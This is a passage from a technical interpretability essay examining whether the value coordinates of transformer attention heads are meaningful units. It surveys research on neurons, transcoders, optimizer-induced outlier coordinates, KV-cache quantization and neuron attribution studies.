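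This is good evidence that the choice of axes matters. Arora and colleagues suspect the reason is that the activation function privileges the axes of the MLP activations. But a layer has more activations than outputs, so the two bases also differ in size. Randomly rotating the MLP activations would separate these explanations, because it would change the axes but not the number of units. The comparison also included attention layers, but only their outputs after $W_O$, so it doesn't cover value coordinates.

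A small circuit can still be hard to read, and Arora and colleagues examined readability separately. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They took descriptions of these neurons from a catalogue by Choi and colleagues (2024), who had generated 20 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. From the 257 neurons, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening or strengthening one group at a time changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

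Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. So single neurons can have a role that people can describe. But the 23 neurons were picked by hand and made up a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

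Naganna and colleagues found similar evidence in arithmetic. They looked for the neurons that matter when Llama 3 models solve the same calculation written as an equation, as Python code and as a word problem. The three sets of neurons overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 per layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures for addition and subtraction. The neurons respond to patterns such as a result in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and a single neuron can take part in several of these patterns.

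### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined the case for neurons and what learned dictionaries add to it. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the whole layer. Its features are therefore a direct alternative to the layer's own neurons.

To compare neurons fairly with transcoders, which allow few active features, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 50 or so strongest neuron activations per token in each layer. They also counted each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. In a gated MLP, a large positive activation requires the gate and the linear branch both to be large and positive, while a large negative one requires a large gate and a negative linear branch. These two conditions on the input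 are almost unrelated. For example, Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B that has positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

Many transcoder features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neuron features in the dictionary rose from 5.9 per cent in the smallest model to 37.1 per cent in the largest. Neuron features accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 per cent of all feature activations, because they were active far more often than other features. This may help explain why *Scaling Monosemanticity* found so few matches, since it counted features and most features in a dictionary are rarely active.

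The other features were less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with different random starting weights on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, most of the features that both found were neuron features, for most dictionary sizes. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run. The layer has 20,480 neurons if we count positive and negative activations separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

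These results show that the layer computes with neurons, but not that people can read them. An MLP's response to a small change in its input is a sum with one term for each neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron must match that response better than one that doesn't. Neurons are also the same in every run, since only the transcoder starts from new random weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the full layer with only its strongest neurons. Without correction, this changed the model's predictions a lot, as Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025. But after they trained a single linear map on the layer's pruned output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

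### Where single neurons fail

Neurons did clearly worse on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases and chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. They then checked the text that activated each unit most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none, although the neurons' average detection score was 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A neuron can evidently help to detect a phrase and still respond more strongly to something else.

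Kearney's thesis has the same problem. A direction that identifies past tense verbs with 92 per cent accuracy in a balanced test might still respond most strongly to something else in ordinary text. The thesis shows that neuron directions carry information about these concepts, but not that these concepts are what the neurons mean.

How readable a neuron is also depends on how active it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily the texts that activate a unit can be distinguished from other texts. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. Across the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder features' scores. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several groups, each with its own coherent topic. This may account for part of the disagreement between studies, since neurons look much more readable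 when researchers examine only the top examples than when they sample more widely.

In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations made up by neuron features also varied with depth, from almost none in the early layers to more than half from the middle of the model onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, though they note that the early-layer numbers also depend on how the transcoder is initialized and trained.

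Some concepts appear to need several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no dedicated neuron for the colour. Transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons did isolate "red". When such a feature is active, the activations of one of its neurons form a separate cluster, as expected under superposition and similar to the code feature in the two-neuron example. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this single case as preliminary evidence.

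The number of neurons may also affect how readable they are. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons, divided into groups of which only a few are active for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron responded to the right two-word phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases, far more than in ordinary models. This fits the idea that a shortage of neurons forces features to share them.

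A privileged basis therefore makes single units worth examining, but it doesn't guarantee that each has one meaning. Neurons are most readable when they are strongly active and when we treat positive and negative activations separately. Judging an activation's strength and sign requires a zero point. The activation function fixes one for neurons, but value coordinates in layers with an output bias have none.

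## Does training favour some value coordinates?

The symmetry proof does not settle whether training moves features onto particular axes. Training does favour some coordinates in the residual stream. The main suspected cause is the Adam optimizer, which could favour some value coordinates in the same way. However, engineers who compress value vectors have found little sign of this, and no published measurement seems to test it directly.

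### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large models certain residual stream coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though the architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes and a feature should therefore spread over all the coordinates. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues examined this effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

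A fixed threshold has to suit the scale of a model's activations, so they also looked for a more general test and chose kurtosis. For one token's vector $x$, with $d$ entries and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power gives great weight to entries far from the mean, so a few very large entries raise the kurtosis sharply. Kurtosis is about 3 for numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

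A space without preferred axes should also give a kurtosis of about 3. Each feature in such a space points in a random direction, which we can generate by drawing every entry from the same Gaussian distribution and rescaling the result. An activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A sum of scaled Gaussian numbers is again Gaussian, so the kurtosis should average about 3 over many tokens.

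The model's kurtosis was far above 3. As a control, Elhage and colleagues applied one random rotation to all the vectors, and the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation preserves every length and angle, so the high kurtosis must depend on the original axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 wouldn't rule out a preferred basis, because features aligned with the axes could have Gaussian-distributed strengths.

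Layer normalization was an obvious candidate for the cause, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model with a simpler normalization that acts the same way in every basis, but the model's tails were at least as heavy.

Another candidate was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used a single rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate rotation for every read and write. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3.

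In the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared after the rotation, in the coordinates in which the layers compute, while the model with independent rotations had only small tails there. The outliers therefore depend on the basis in which the network stores its weights, and they become large only when many layers use the same basis. Adam rescales each stored weight separately and was the strongest basis-dependent operation left on the list, though Elhage and colleagues did not call this proof that Adam causes the outliers.

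### Later tests of the Adam explanation

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) tested the suspicion by training GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using different optimizers and measuring kurtosis in the residual stream. One of the optimizers tested, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

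| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

RMSProp also rescales each weight separately, while SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one step size for all weights. OrthoAdam is the most informative case because it adapts step sizes as Adam does and changes only the basis.

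All five runs also changed the architecture, using a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing and a normalization with a single scale for all coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues went back to the standard softmax, the kurtosis with OrthoAdam rose to 323. With a separate scale for each coordinate, it rose to between 188 and 381, depending on the type of normalization. So Adam isn't the only cause of high kurtosis. In a longer run with the standard softmax, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis of later tokens from 142 to 20, but the first token's only from 515 to 446.

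He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reached a similar conclusion with other optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, which rotate the gradients into a basis that they estimate during training and rescale them there. In a model with 125 million parameters and standard normalization, switching from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to SOAP lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. In an architecture without the usual normalization layers, the same switch lowered it from 12.0 to 1.2. They compute the typical size of each coordinate over many inputs, then take the kurtosis of these sizes without subtracting their mean. Their scale therefore starts at 1, and we can't compare these values with the other numbers in this section.

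They also reduced the outliers by lowering the learning rate or making Adam less adaptive. They attribute the most extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that adapt the step size of each weight. At 7 billion parameters, a standard model trained with AdamW had a kurtosis of over 600, compared with less than 10 for a model without the normalization layers.

Later results are consistent with this but separate the causes less well. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with Muon, an optimizer that doesn't rescale weights individually. The model tolerated 4-bit quantization much better than a comparison model trained with Adam, but they had also changed the normalization and the embeddings. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had slightly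 lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks than those fine-tuned with Adam.

*S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) studied the vision models CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Outliers grew with the amount of pre-training, and fine-tuning with Muon did little to remove them. The paper attributes this growth to prolonged training with AdamW. This is weak evidence about spaces without a preferred basis, because the three models differ in more than the length of their training and the outliers were in feed-forward layers, where the activation function already privileges the axes.

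### Rotating value space during training

The same reasoning applies to a head's value space. Suppose we rotate it with a matrix $Q$ before training starts, so that the head begins with $QW_V$ and $W_OQ^{\top}$. The rotated head computes the same function as the original, and its gradients are rotated in the same way. If $G$ is the original gradient for $W_V$, the rotated head's gradient is $QG$. Whether the two heads stay rotated copies of each other depends on what the optimizer does with the gradient:

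- SGD subtracts the gradient times a learning rate $\eta$. The rotated head moves to $QW_V - \eta QG = Q(W_V - \eta G)$, which is the original head's new matrix, rotated by $Q$. Momentum doesn't change this, because it is a weighted sum of past gradients.
- Muon splits the momentum matrix into $USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold its singular vectors and $S$ its singular values, and uses $UV^{\top}$ as the step. The rotated momentum is $(QU)SV^{\top}$, so the step is $QUV^{\top}$. This is the original step, rotated by $Q$.
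- Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This division acts on each entry separately, so it doesn't commute with $Q$.

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues prove that SGD commutes with any rotation of a network's weights, which includes rotations of value space. Shampoo and SOAP also commute with rotations of value space, because the bases they estimate rotate with the gradients.

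A small example of the difference is a head with two value dimensions and a residual stream with one coordinate, so that $W_V$ has only two entries. Let the gradient for $W_V$ be (1, 0.1), and let $Q$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. On the first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value, leaving only the signs. The table gives the direction of each optimizer's first step, omitting the learning rate and the minus sign.

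| Optimizer | Original head | Rotated head | Rotated head's step, turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 0.1) | (0.64, 0.78) | (1, 0.1) |
| Muon | (0.995, 0.0995) | (0.63, 0.77) | (0.995, 0.0995) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

With SGD and Muon, both heads learn the same thing. With Adam, they change in different directions after a single step.

If the starting weights are Gaussian, every rotation of them is equally likely. SGD and Muon preserve this symmetry, so across many training runs neither optimiser can favour one set of perpendicular axes in value space. This holds even when Muon users train the embeddings with Adam, as they usually do, because rotating value space doesn't change the embeddings.

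Adam preserves only a smaller symmetry, as it commutes with reordering the value coordinates and flipping their signs. It therefore does not favour coordinate 17 over coordinate 18, and a feature that lands on one coordinate in one run could land on another, with the opposite sign, in the next.

This shows that Adam can favour value coordinates, but not that the effect is noticeable. It may well be weaker than in the residual stream. All layers share the residual stream's basis, and the outliers nearly disappeared when Elhage and colleagues gave each layer its own basis. In an ordinary head, by contrast, only $W_V$ and $W_O$ use the basis of value space. Kaul and colleagues also found that normalization layers with a separate scale for each coordinate were a cause of outliers, and value vectors in a standard transformer don't pass through such a layer.

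### What weight decay does

The architecture allows any invertible matrix $M$ in value space, including one that stretches some directions. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes most of this freedom. In plain gradient descent, it amounts to adding a loss penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, $\|W_V\|^2 + \|W_O\|^2$.

Suppose a coordinate's row of $W_V$ and column of $W_O$ both have a squared length of 1. Doubling the row and halving the column leaves the head's function unchanged but raises the sum of the squared lengths from 2 to 4.25. The penalty on this sum therefore favours a row and column of equal length.

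For a whole head, the balanced state is $W_V W_V^{\top} = W_O^{\top} W_O$. Call this shared matrix $P$, and suppose that the head uses all 64 of its dimensions, so that $P$ is invertible. After an edit $M$, the sum of the squared weights is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big((S + S^{-1})P\big), \qquad S = M^{\top}M.$$

For each eigenvalue $s$ of $S$, the matrix $S + S^{-1}$ has an eigenvalue $s + 1/s$, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only if $s = 1$. The edit therefore leaves the penalty at its minimum only if $M^{\top}M$ is the identity, so $M$ must be a rotation or a reflection.

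Training with weight decay moves a head towards this state. Gradient flow alone conserves the difference $W_V W_V^{\top} - W_O^{\top} W_O$, but weight decay makes it shrink exponentially, leaving only rotations and reflections of the value coordinates free. With AdamW, this result is only approximate, because Adam's rescaling can disturb the balance.

The lengths of value vectors and the angles between them are thus less arbitrary in a trained model than the architecture alone would allow. Weight decay still doesn't favour any axes, because rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. A penalty that pushes individual weights to zero, like those used to train models with sparse weights, would favour some axes.

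### Training GPT-2 with a rotated Adam

Maes and colleagues measured how much Adam's performance depends on the basis. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model as usual, except that they rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated Adam's steps back. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16 per cent. It slowed the training of a vision transformer by 96 per cent but hardly affected an image model without attention.

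They also rotated one type of layer at a time, treating queries, keys and values as separate layers. Rotating most types made little difference. The exceptions were the embeddings, which had the largest effect, and the value layers. However, the details don't support the conclusion that the value coordinates are special to Adam.

In GPT-2, each row of a layer's value matrix holds the weights of one value coordinate, and each column holds the weights from one residual stream coordinate. Maes and colleagues used rotations that mix these weights in different ways:

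| Rotation | What it mixes in a value matrix | Does it mix value coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | weights within one row | no |
| Input-wise | weights within one column | yes, across all heads |
| Layer-wise | all weights of the layer | yes, across all heads |

The rotation that slowed training was layer-wise, so it disturbed both the rows and the columns. Performance didn't improve when Maes and colleagues switched to output-wise rotations of the value layers. These rotations keep each value coordinate's weights together and mix only the residual stream coordinates it reads from, so the basis of the residual stream may explain the whole slowdown. Maes and colleagues don't report an input-wise run on the value layers alone. Such a run would have mixed the heads, which the architecture keeps separate.

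We can't tell from training speed whether Adam favours the axes within a head. Suppose we run Adam in a rotated basis for value space, with the same rotation for $W_V$ and $W_O$. The head's function doesn't depend on this rotation, so the run is equivalent to an ordinary run from rotated starting weights. If the starting weights are Gaussian, the rotated ones are just as likely as the originals, so the loss will be the same on average. This holds even if Adam strongly favours the axes in which it works, because the favoured axes would just point in other directions. We therefore have to look for them in the activations.

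Maes and colleagues also found rotations that work better for Adam than the standard axes. Every few hundred steps, they computed the singular vectors of each layer's gradient and ran Adam in that basis, which trained GPT-2 noticeably faster.

### Evidence from compressed keys and values

When a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers quantize it. They have therefore examined the coordinates of keys and values, which they call channels, in many models.

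Outlier coordinates make quantization harder. With two bits per number, all the numbers in a group share four levels between the group's minimum and maximum. If most numbers lie between −1 and 1 but one is 29, the levels are −1, 9, 19 and 29, and all the ordinary numbers round to −1. If the same coordinate is large for every token, grouping the numbers by coordinate helps, because the large ones then share a group. Otherwise, engineers can group them by token.

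*KIVI* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2024) found a few fixed coordinates with very large magnitudes in the keys of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B, but no obvious outlier pattern in the values. This matches its error measurements for Llama-2-13B, where grouping by token gave three times the error of grouping by coordinate for keys, but only about 1.2 times for values. The small difference for values doesn't require preferred axes, since coordinates in an arbitrary basis can also differ somewhat in size.

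In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues found that grouping the values by coordinate at two bits cut the model's score on a question-answering test from 66 to about 3, while with values grouped by token and keys by coordinate it fell only to 64. The attention pattern explains this difference, so it isn't evidence for special value coordinates. A head puts most of its attention on a few tokens, and grouping by token keeps the errors of the other tokens from spreading to them. Grouping by coordinate made the error in the head's result about 14 times larger, even though the error in the stored values was slightly smaller.

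*KVQuant* (2024) found both outlier coordinates and outlier tokens in the values of LLaMA-7B, but these were less extreme than the outlier coordinates in the keys and followed no fixed pattern. Grouping by coordinate improved accuracy for keys but not for values.

Later work mostly agrees that values are more uniform than keys:

- *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) plots one head in which some key coordinates are exceptionally large and the values have no distinctive pattern.
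- *OScaR* (2026) describes the magnitudes of values as relatively uniform.
- *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) finds that the value coordinates within a head differ less than key coordinates in how much they affect the loss, and that they are less correlated with one another.

*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a range of modern models, very large entries appear consistently in certain regions of queries and keys, but not of values. The paper traces them to rotary encoding. This fits the symmetry argument, because rotary encoding gives queries and keys preferred planes and doesn't act on values. The large coordinates in keys are therefore weak evidence of what Adam alone would do in value space.

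These studies make it unlikely that value vectors commonly have fixed outlier coordinates as extreme as those in keys, but they don't rule out a milder preference for the axes. Most of them test for coordinates that are large on nearly every token. A coordinate that behaves like a readable neuron would instead be close to zero on most tokens and large on a few, so its average magnitude could be ordinary.

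Quantization methods that first rotate the activations provide another indirect test. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates activations throughout a model, including its KV cache. Its 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B kept 99 per cent of the original's zero-shot performance. SpinQuant, which He and colleagues describe as an extension of QuaRot, learns its rotations instead of choosing them at random. These methods rotate several kinds of activation, so their overall results don't show how much rotating the values helped. If rotating only the values made them easier to quantize, that would suggest that their original axes were special.

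### How to test value coordinates directly

The closest published measurement is in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the kurtosis of queries, keys and values during training, because large outliers can make training with 8-bit numbers fail. In one failed run, the kurtosis began to rise abnormally after about 3 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at around 15 billion. In another model, later layers had much larger outliers than earlier ones.

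These figures pool queries, keys and values, so the values may have contributed little to them. Pooling can also create heavy tails by itself. For example, if half the numbers come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 3, the combined kurtosis is 4.9, although each half has a kurtosis of 3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were monitoring training stability, not looking for preferred axes, and they didn't include a random-rotation control.

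A direct test would follow the method of Elhage and colleagues, one head at a time:

1. Record the head's value vectors on a large sample of text.
2. Compute the kurtosis of the 64 entries for each token and average it over the tokens.
3. Rotate all the vectors with the same random matrix, measure again, and repeat this with many different rotations.

For 64 numbers, the kurtosis is about 62 if only one of them is non-zero. If they are independent and Gaussian, it averages about 2.9, slightly below 3 because the sample is small. Random rotations of any vector also give 2.9 on average. A single rotation isn't enough to estimate this average, because the value vectors of one head can all point in similar directions, and the result then depends on where that rotation sends them.

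The same test works for result vectors, but it is probably less sensitive there. When a head spreads its attention over many tokens, it averages their value vectors, and averages of many numbers tend to look Gaussian even when the numbers themselves don't.

It would also help to run the test on two otherwise identical models, one trained with Adam and one with Muon. If heavy tails that vanish under rotation appeared only in the Adam model, this would be good evidence that Adam favours value coordinates. If they appeared in both, something other than Adam would have to be responsible.

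High kurtosis would show that some axes are special, but not that they have a meaning. Suppose coordinate 17 equals 30 on every token, while the other 63 entries are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis is then about 54, and rotation would lower it to about 2.9 on average. Yet coordinate 17 carries no information about the text, because it never changes. The outliers in the residual stream may be like this. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suggest that they are a by-product of the optimizer and don't represent any feature.

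Measuring each coordinate's kurtosis over many tokens would separate these cases. A coordinate that always equals 30 does not vary, while one that is active only on rare tokens has heavy tails. This measurement also needs the rotation control, because a rare but strong feature gives heavy tails to every direction that overlaps with it. A coordinate with much heavier tails than the rotated ones might still respond to several unrelated things, so only reading the texts that activate it can show whether it has a single meaning.

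## What do studies that treat value coordinates as neurons find?

Several groups have analysed value coordinates as if they were neurons, without first testing whether the axes are special. They find that switching off a small set of units, some of them value coordinates, can destroy a model's ability to answer factual questions or to write in a given language. Similar effects could appear in a randomly rotated basis, so these results don't show that the individual coordinates are natural units.

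### A head's output as a sum over coordinates

Let $u_k$ be row $k$ of a head's value matrix $W_V$, and let $w_k$ be column $k$ of its output matrix $W_O$. The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$W_O r_i = \sum_{k=1}^{64} r_{i,k}\, w_k, \qquad r_{i,k} = \sum_j A_{i,j}\,(u_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each term is a number multiplied by a fixed direction in the residual stream, as in an MLP layer's sum over neurons. $w_k$ corresponds to a neuron's output weights and $u_k$ to its input weights, and attention-weighted averaging takes the place of the nonlinear function.

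Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call $u_k$ a "subkey" and $w_k$ a "subvalue", and treat each pair as an attention neuron. By this count, GPT2-large has 46,080 attention neurons and 184,320 MLP neurons, and Llama-7B has 131,072 attention neurons and 352,256 MLP neurons.

### Attributing answers to single coordinates

Yu and Ananiadou looked for the neurons that directly raise the probability of a correct answer. They took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. If a neuron in an attention layer adds the vector $c$ to the residual stream $h$, its importance for the answer token $t$ is

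$$\mathrm{Imp}(c) = \log p(t \mid h + c) - \log p(t \mid h).$$

They compute these probabilities by applying the model's final output matrix to $h + c$ and to $h$, as if no further layers followed.

For each sentence, they then set the weights of the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 MLP neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer fell by 99.2 per cent in GPT2-large and 99.6 per cent in Llama-7B. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14 per cent. The 300 selected neurons make up less than 0.2 per cent of the neurons in either model.

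This test doesn't separate the two kinds of neuron, and the MLP neurons may account for much of the effect. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed ten MLP neurons per sentence, the average probability fell from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT2-large and from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B. They compared their importance score with seven alternatives, but only for MLP neurons.

To see whether the important neurons have a meaning, the study took the dot product of each neuron's output direction with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For most of the important neurons, these tokens were related to the predicted answers. For example, the top tokens for coordinate 70 of head 12 in layer 23 of Llama-7B include "German", "Greek", "Netherlands", "Dutch" and "Norwegian".

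This looks like a readable neuron, but the importance score favours coordinates whose output directions raise the answer, so we should expect related tokens at the top of their lists. The same head ranks first in Llama-7B for languages, capitals and countries. If most of what it writes concerns countries, mixtures of its coordinates may also have countries at the top of their lists.

*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) builds on this work and repeats its definitions of attention subkeys and subvalues, but it scores and switches off only MLP neurons. The method averages GPT2-large's final-layer activations over 2,000 example sentences to get a vector for a concept. It then feeds this vector into the model and ranks neurons by how much deleting each one changes the probabilities of words related to the concept.

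In one test, the model had to predict the gender of people described in short biographies. Deleting 11 MLP neurons that Kavuri and colleagues had selected for male stereotypes cut the accuracy for men from 98.4 to 5.0 per cent, while the accuracy for women rose from 95.1 to 99.2 per cent. This result doesn't show whether value coordinates would work as well.

### Reading the weights through the vocabulary

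Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, studied the same pairs of vectors without running the model on text. They split each head's OV matrix into one simple matrix per coordinate,

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k w_k u_k^{\top},$$

and call the vectors in this sum "subheads". In GPT-2 medium, they listed the 100 vocabulary items that best match each $u_k$ and the 100 that best match each $w_k$. The two lists for the same coordinate overlapped more than lists that they had paired at random within a layer. A value coordinate thus tends to read and write related words, as we might expect of a unit with a meaning.

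However, we can expect this similarity in any basis if heads tend to write what they read. Suppose $W_V$ and $W_O$ are both the identity. Every coordinate then reads and writes along the same direction, and this remains true after any rotation. More generally, the dot products of a head's matched pairs add up to

$$\sum_k u_k \cdot w_k = \operatorname{tr}(W_O W_V),$$

which depends only on the OV matrix. If this trace is positive, matched pairs are similar on average in every basis. Mismatched pairs within the head have an average dot product of zero over random rotations, so even a stricter test that shuffled pairs within each head wouldn't show that the axes are special.

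Rotation can somewhat change the overlap between two lists of 100 tokens, because that overlap isn't a dot product. If the overlap were clearly greater in the original coordinates than in rotated ones, that would be evidence that the original axes are special. Dar and colleagues seem to have compared the matched pairs only with shuffled pairs.

They also fine-tuned the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify movie reviews, and projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. The changes in $W_V$ often gave words such as "amazing" and "masterpiece", sometimes only after they reversed the sign. The changes in $W_O$ didn't show this pattern. The result for $W_V$ doesn't require special coordinates either. If fine-tuning adds the same sentiment direction to many rows, most mixtures of those rows will contain it, with either sign.

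### Neurons for languages and for safety

Other studies define neurons more broadly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which includes queries, keys and values as well as MLP layers. They find the neurons for a language as follows:

1. For each document in the language, estimate how much each layer's output would change if a given neuron's weights were zero. The length of this change is the neuron's importance.
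2. Keep the neurons whose importance exceeds a threshold for every document.

In Vicuna-7B, a Llama-based chat model, deleting about 0.13 per cent of all neurons lowered the average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37. In Mistral-7B, the score fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the scores at 26.7 in Vicuna and 25.7 in Mistral.

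Zhao and colleagues also deleted attention neurons and MLP neurons separately in the middle layers, which they call task-solving layers. The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

| Neurons deleted | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 39.5% | 61.3% | 37.5% |
| Selected attention neurons | 33.7% | 30.3% | 51.2% | 28.9% |
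| Selected MLP neurons | 57.5% | 37.5% | 61.2% | 35.1% |

Deleting the attention neurons had much larger effects, although each deletion removed the same number of neurons. The method had selected neurons for particular languages, but deleting the attention neurons hurt English at least as much as the other languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention in these layers supports reasoning in every language. The attention figures combine queries, keys and values, so they don't show how much the value coordinates contributed.

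Two later papers, *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) and *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), score each value coordinate separately. They measure the importance of coordinate $k$ by the norm of the vector $(r_{1,k}, r_{2,k}, \ldots)$, which contains the coordinate's values at all positions in the text. This score does not depend on $W_O$, so doubling row $k$ of $W_V$ and halving column $k$ of $W_O$ doubles the score without changing the function the model computes. Weight decay limits such rescaling in trained models but does not prevent rotations of the coordinates.

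Findings differ on where the neurons important for safety are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for neurons that matter whenever a model handles harmful requests, and found that they make up less than one per cent of all parameters and lie mostly in attention layers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90 per cent of a model's safety performance by changing the activations of about five per cent of its neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites this second study as placing safety neurons in MLP layers and notes that findings on their location vary. The studies use different methods, and the number of important value coordinates also depends on the choice of axes.

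### How a rotation changes the attribution

The interventions are a good argument for treating value coordinates as neurons. If the coordinates were arbitrary mixtures, we might expect each to matter a little and none to matter much. But a few hundred units out of several hundred thousand can account for almost all of the probability of an answer, while the same number of random units accounts for almost none. The selected units are also useful in practice. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the language-specific neurons of Mistral-7B on 400 documents per language. The average score for Thai rose from 25.6 to 28.5, but fell to 25.2 when they fine-tuned random neurons instead.

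A small example shows why this expectation can fail. Suppose a head has two value dimensions, attends to only one token, and has the identity as its output matrix. The token's value vector is (1, 1), and moving the residual stream along the direction (1, 1) raises the score of the right answer. Each coordinate contributes to that score its value times the dot product of its output column with this direction. We then rotate the value space by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the output matrix.

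| | Original head | Rotated head |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Effect of each output column on the answer | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Contribution of coordinate 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of coordinate 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

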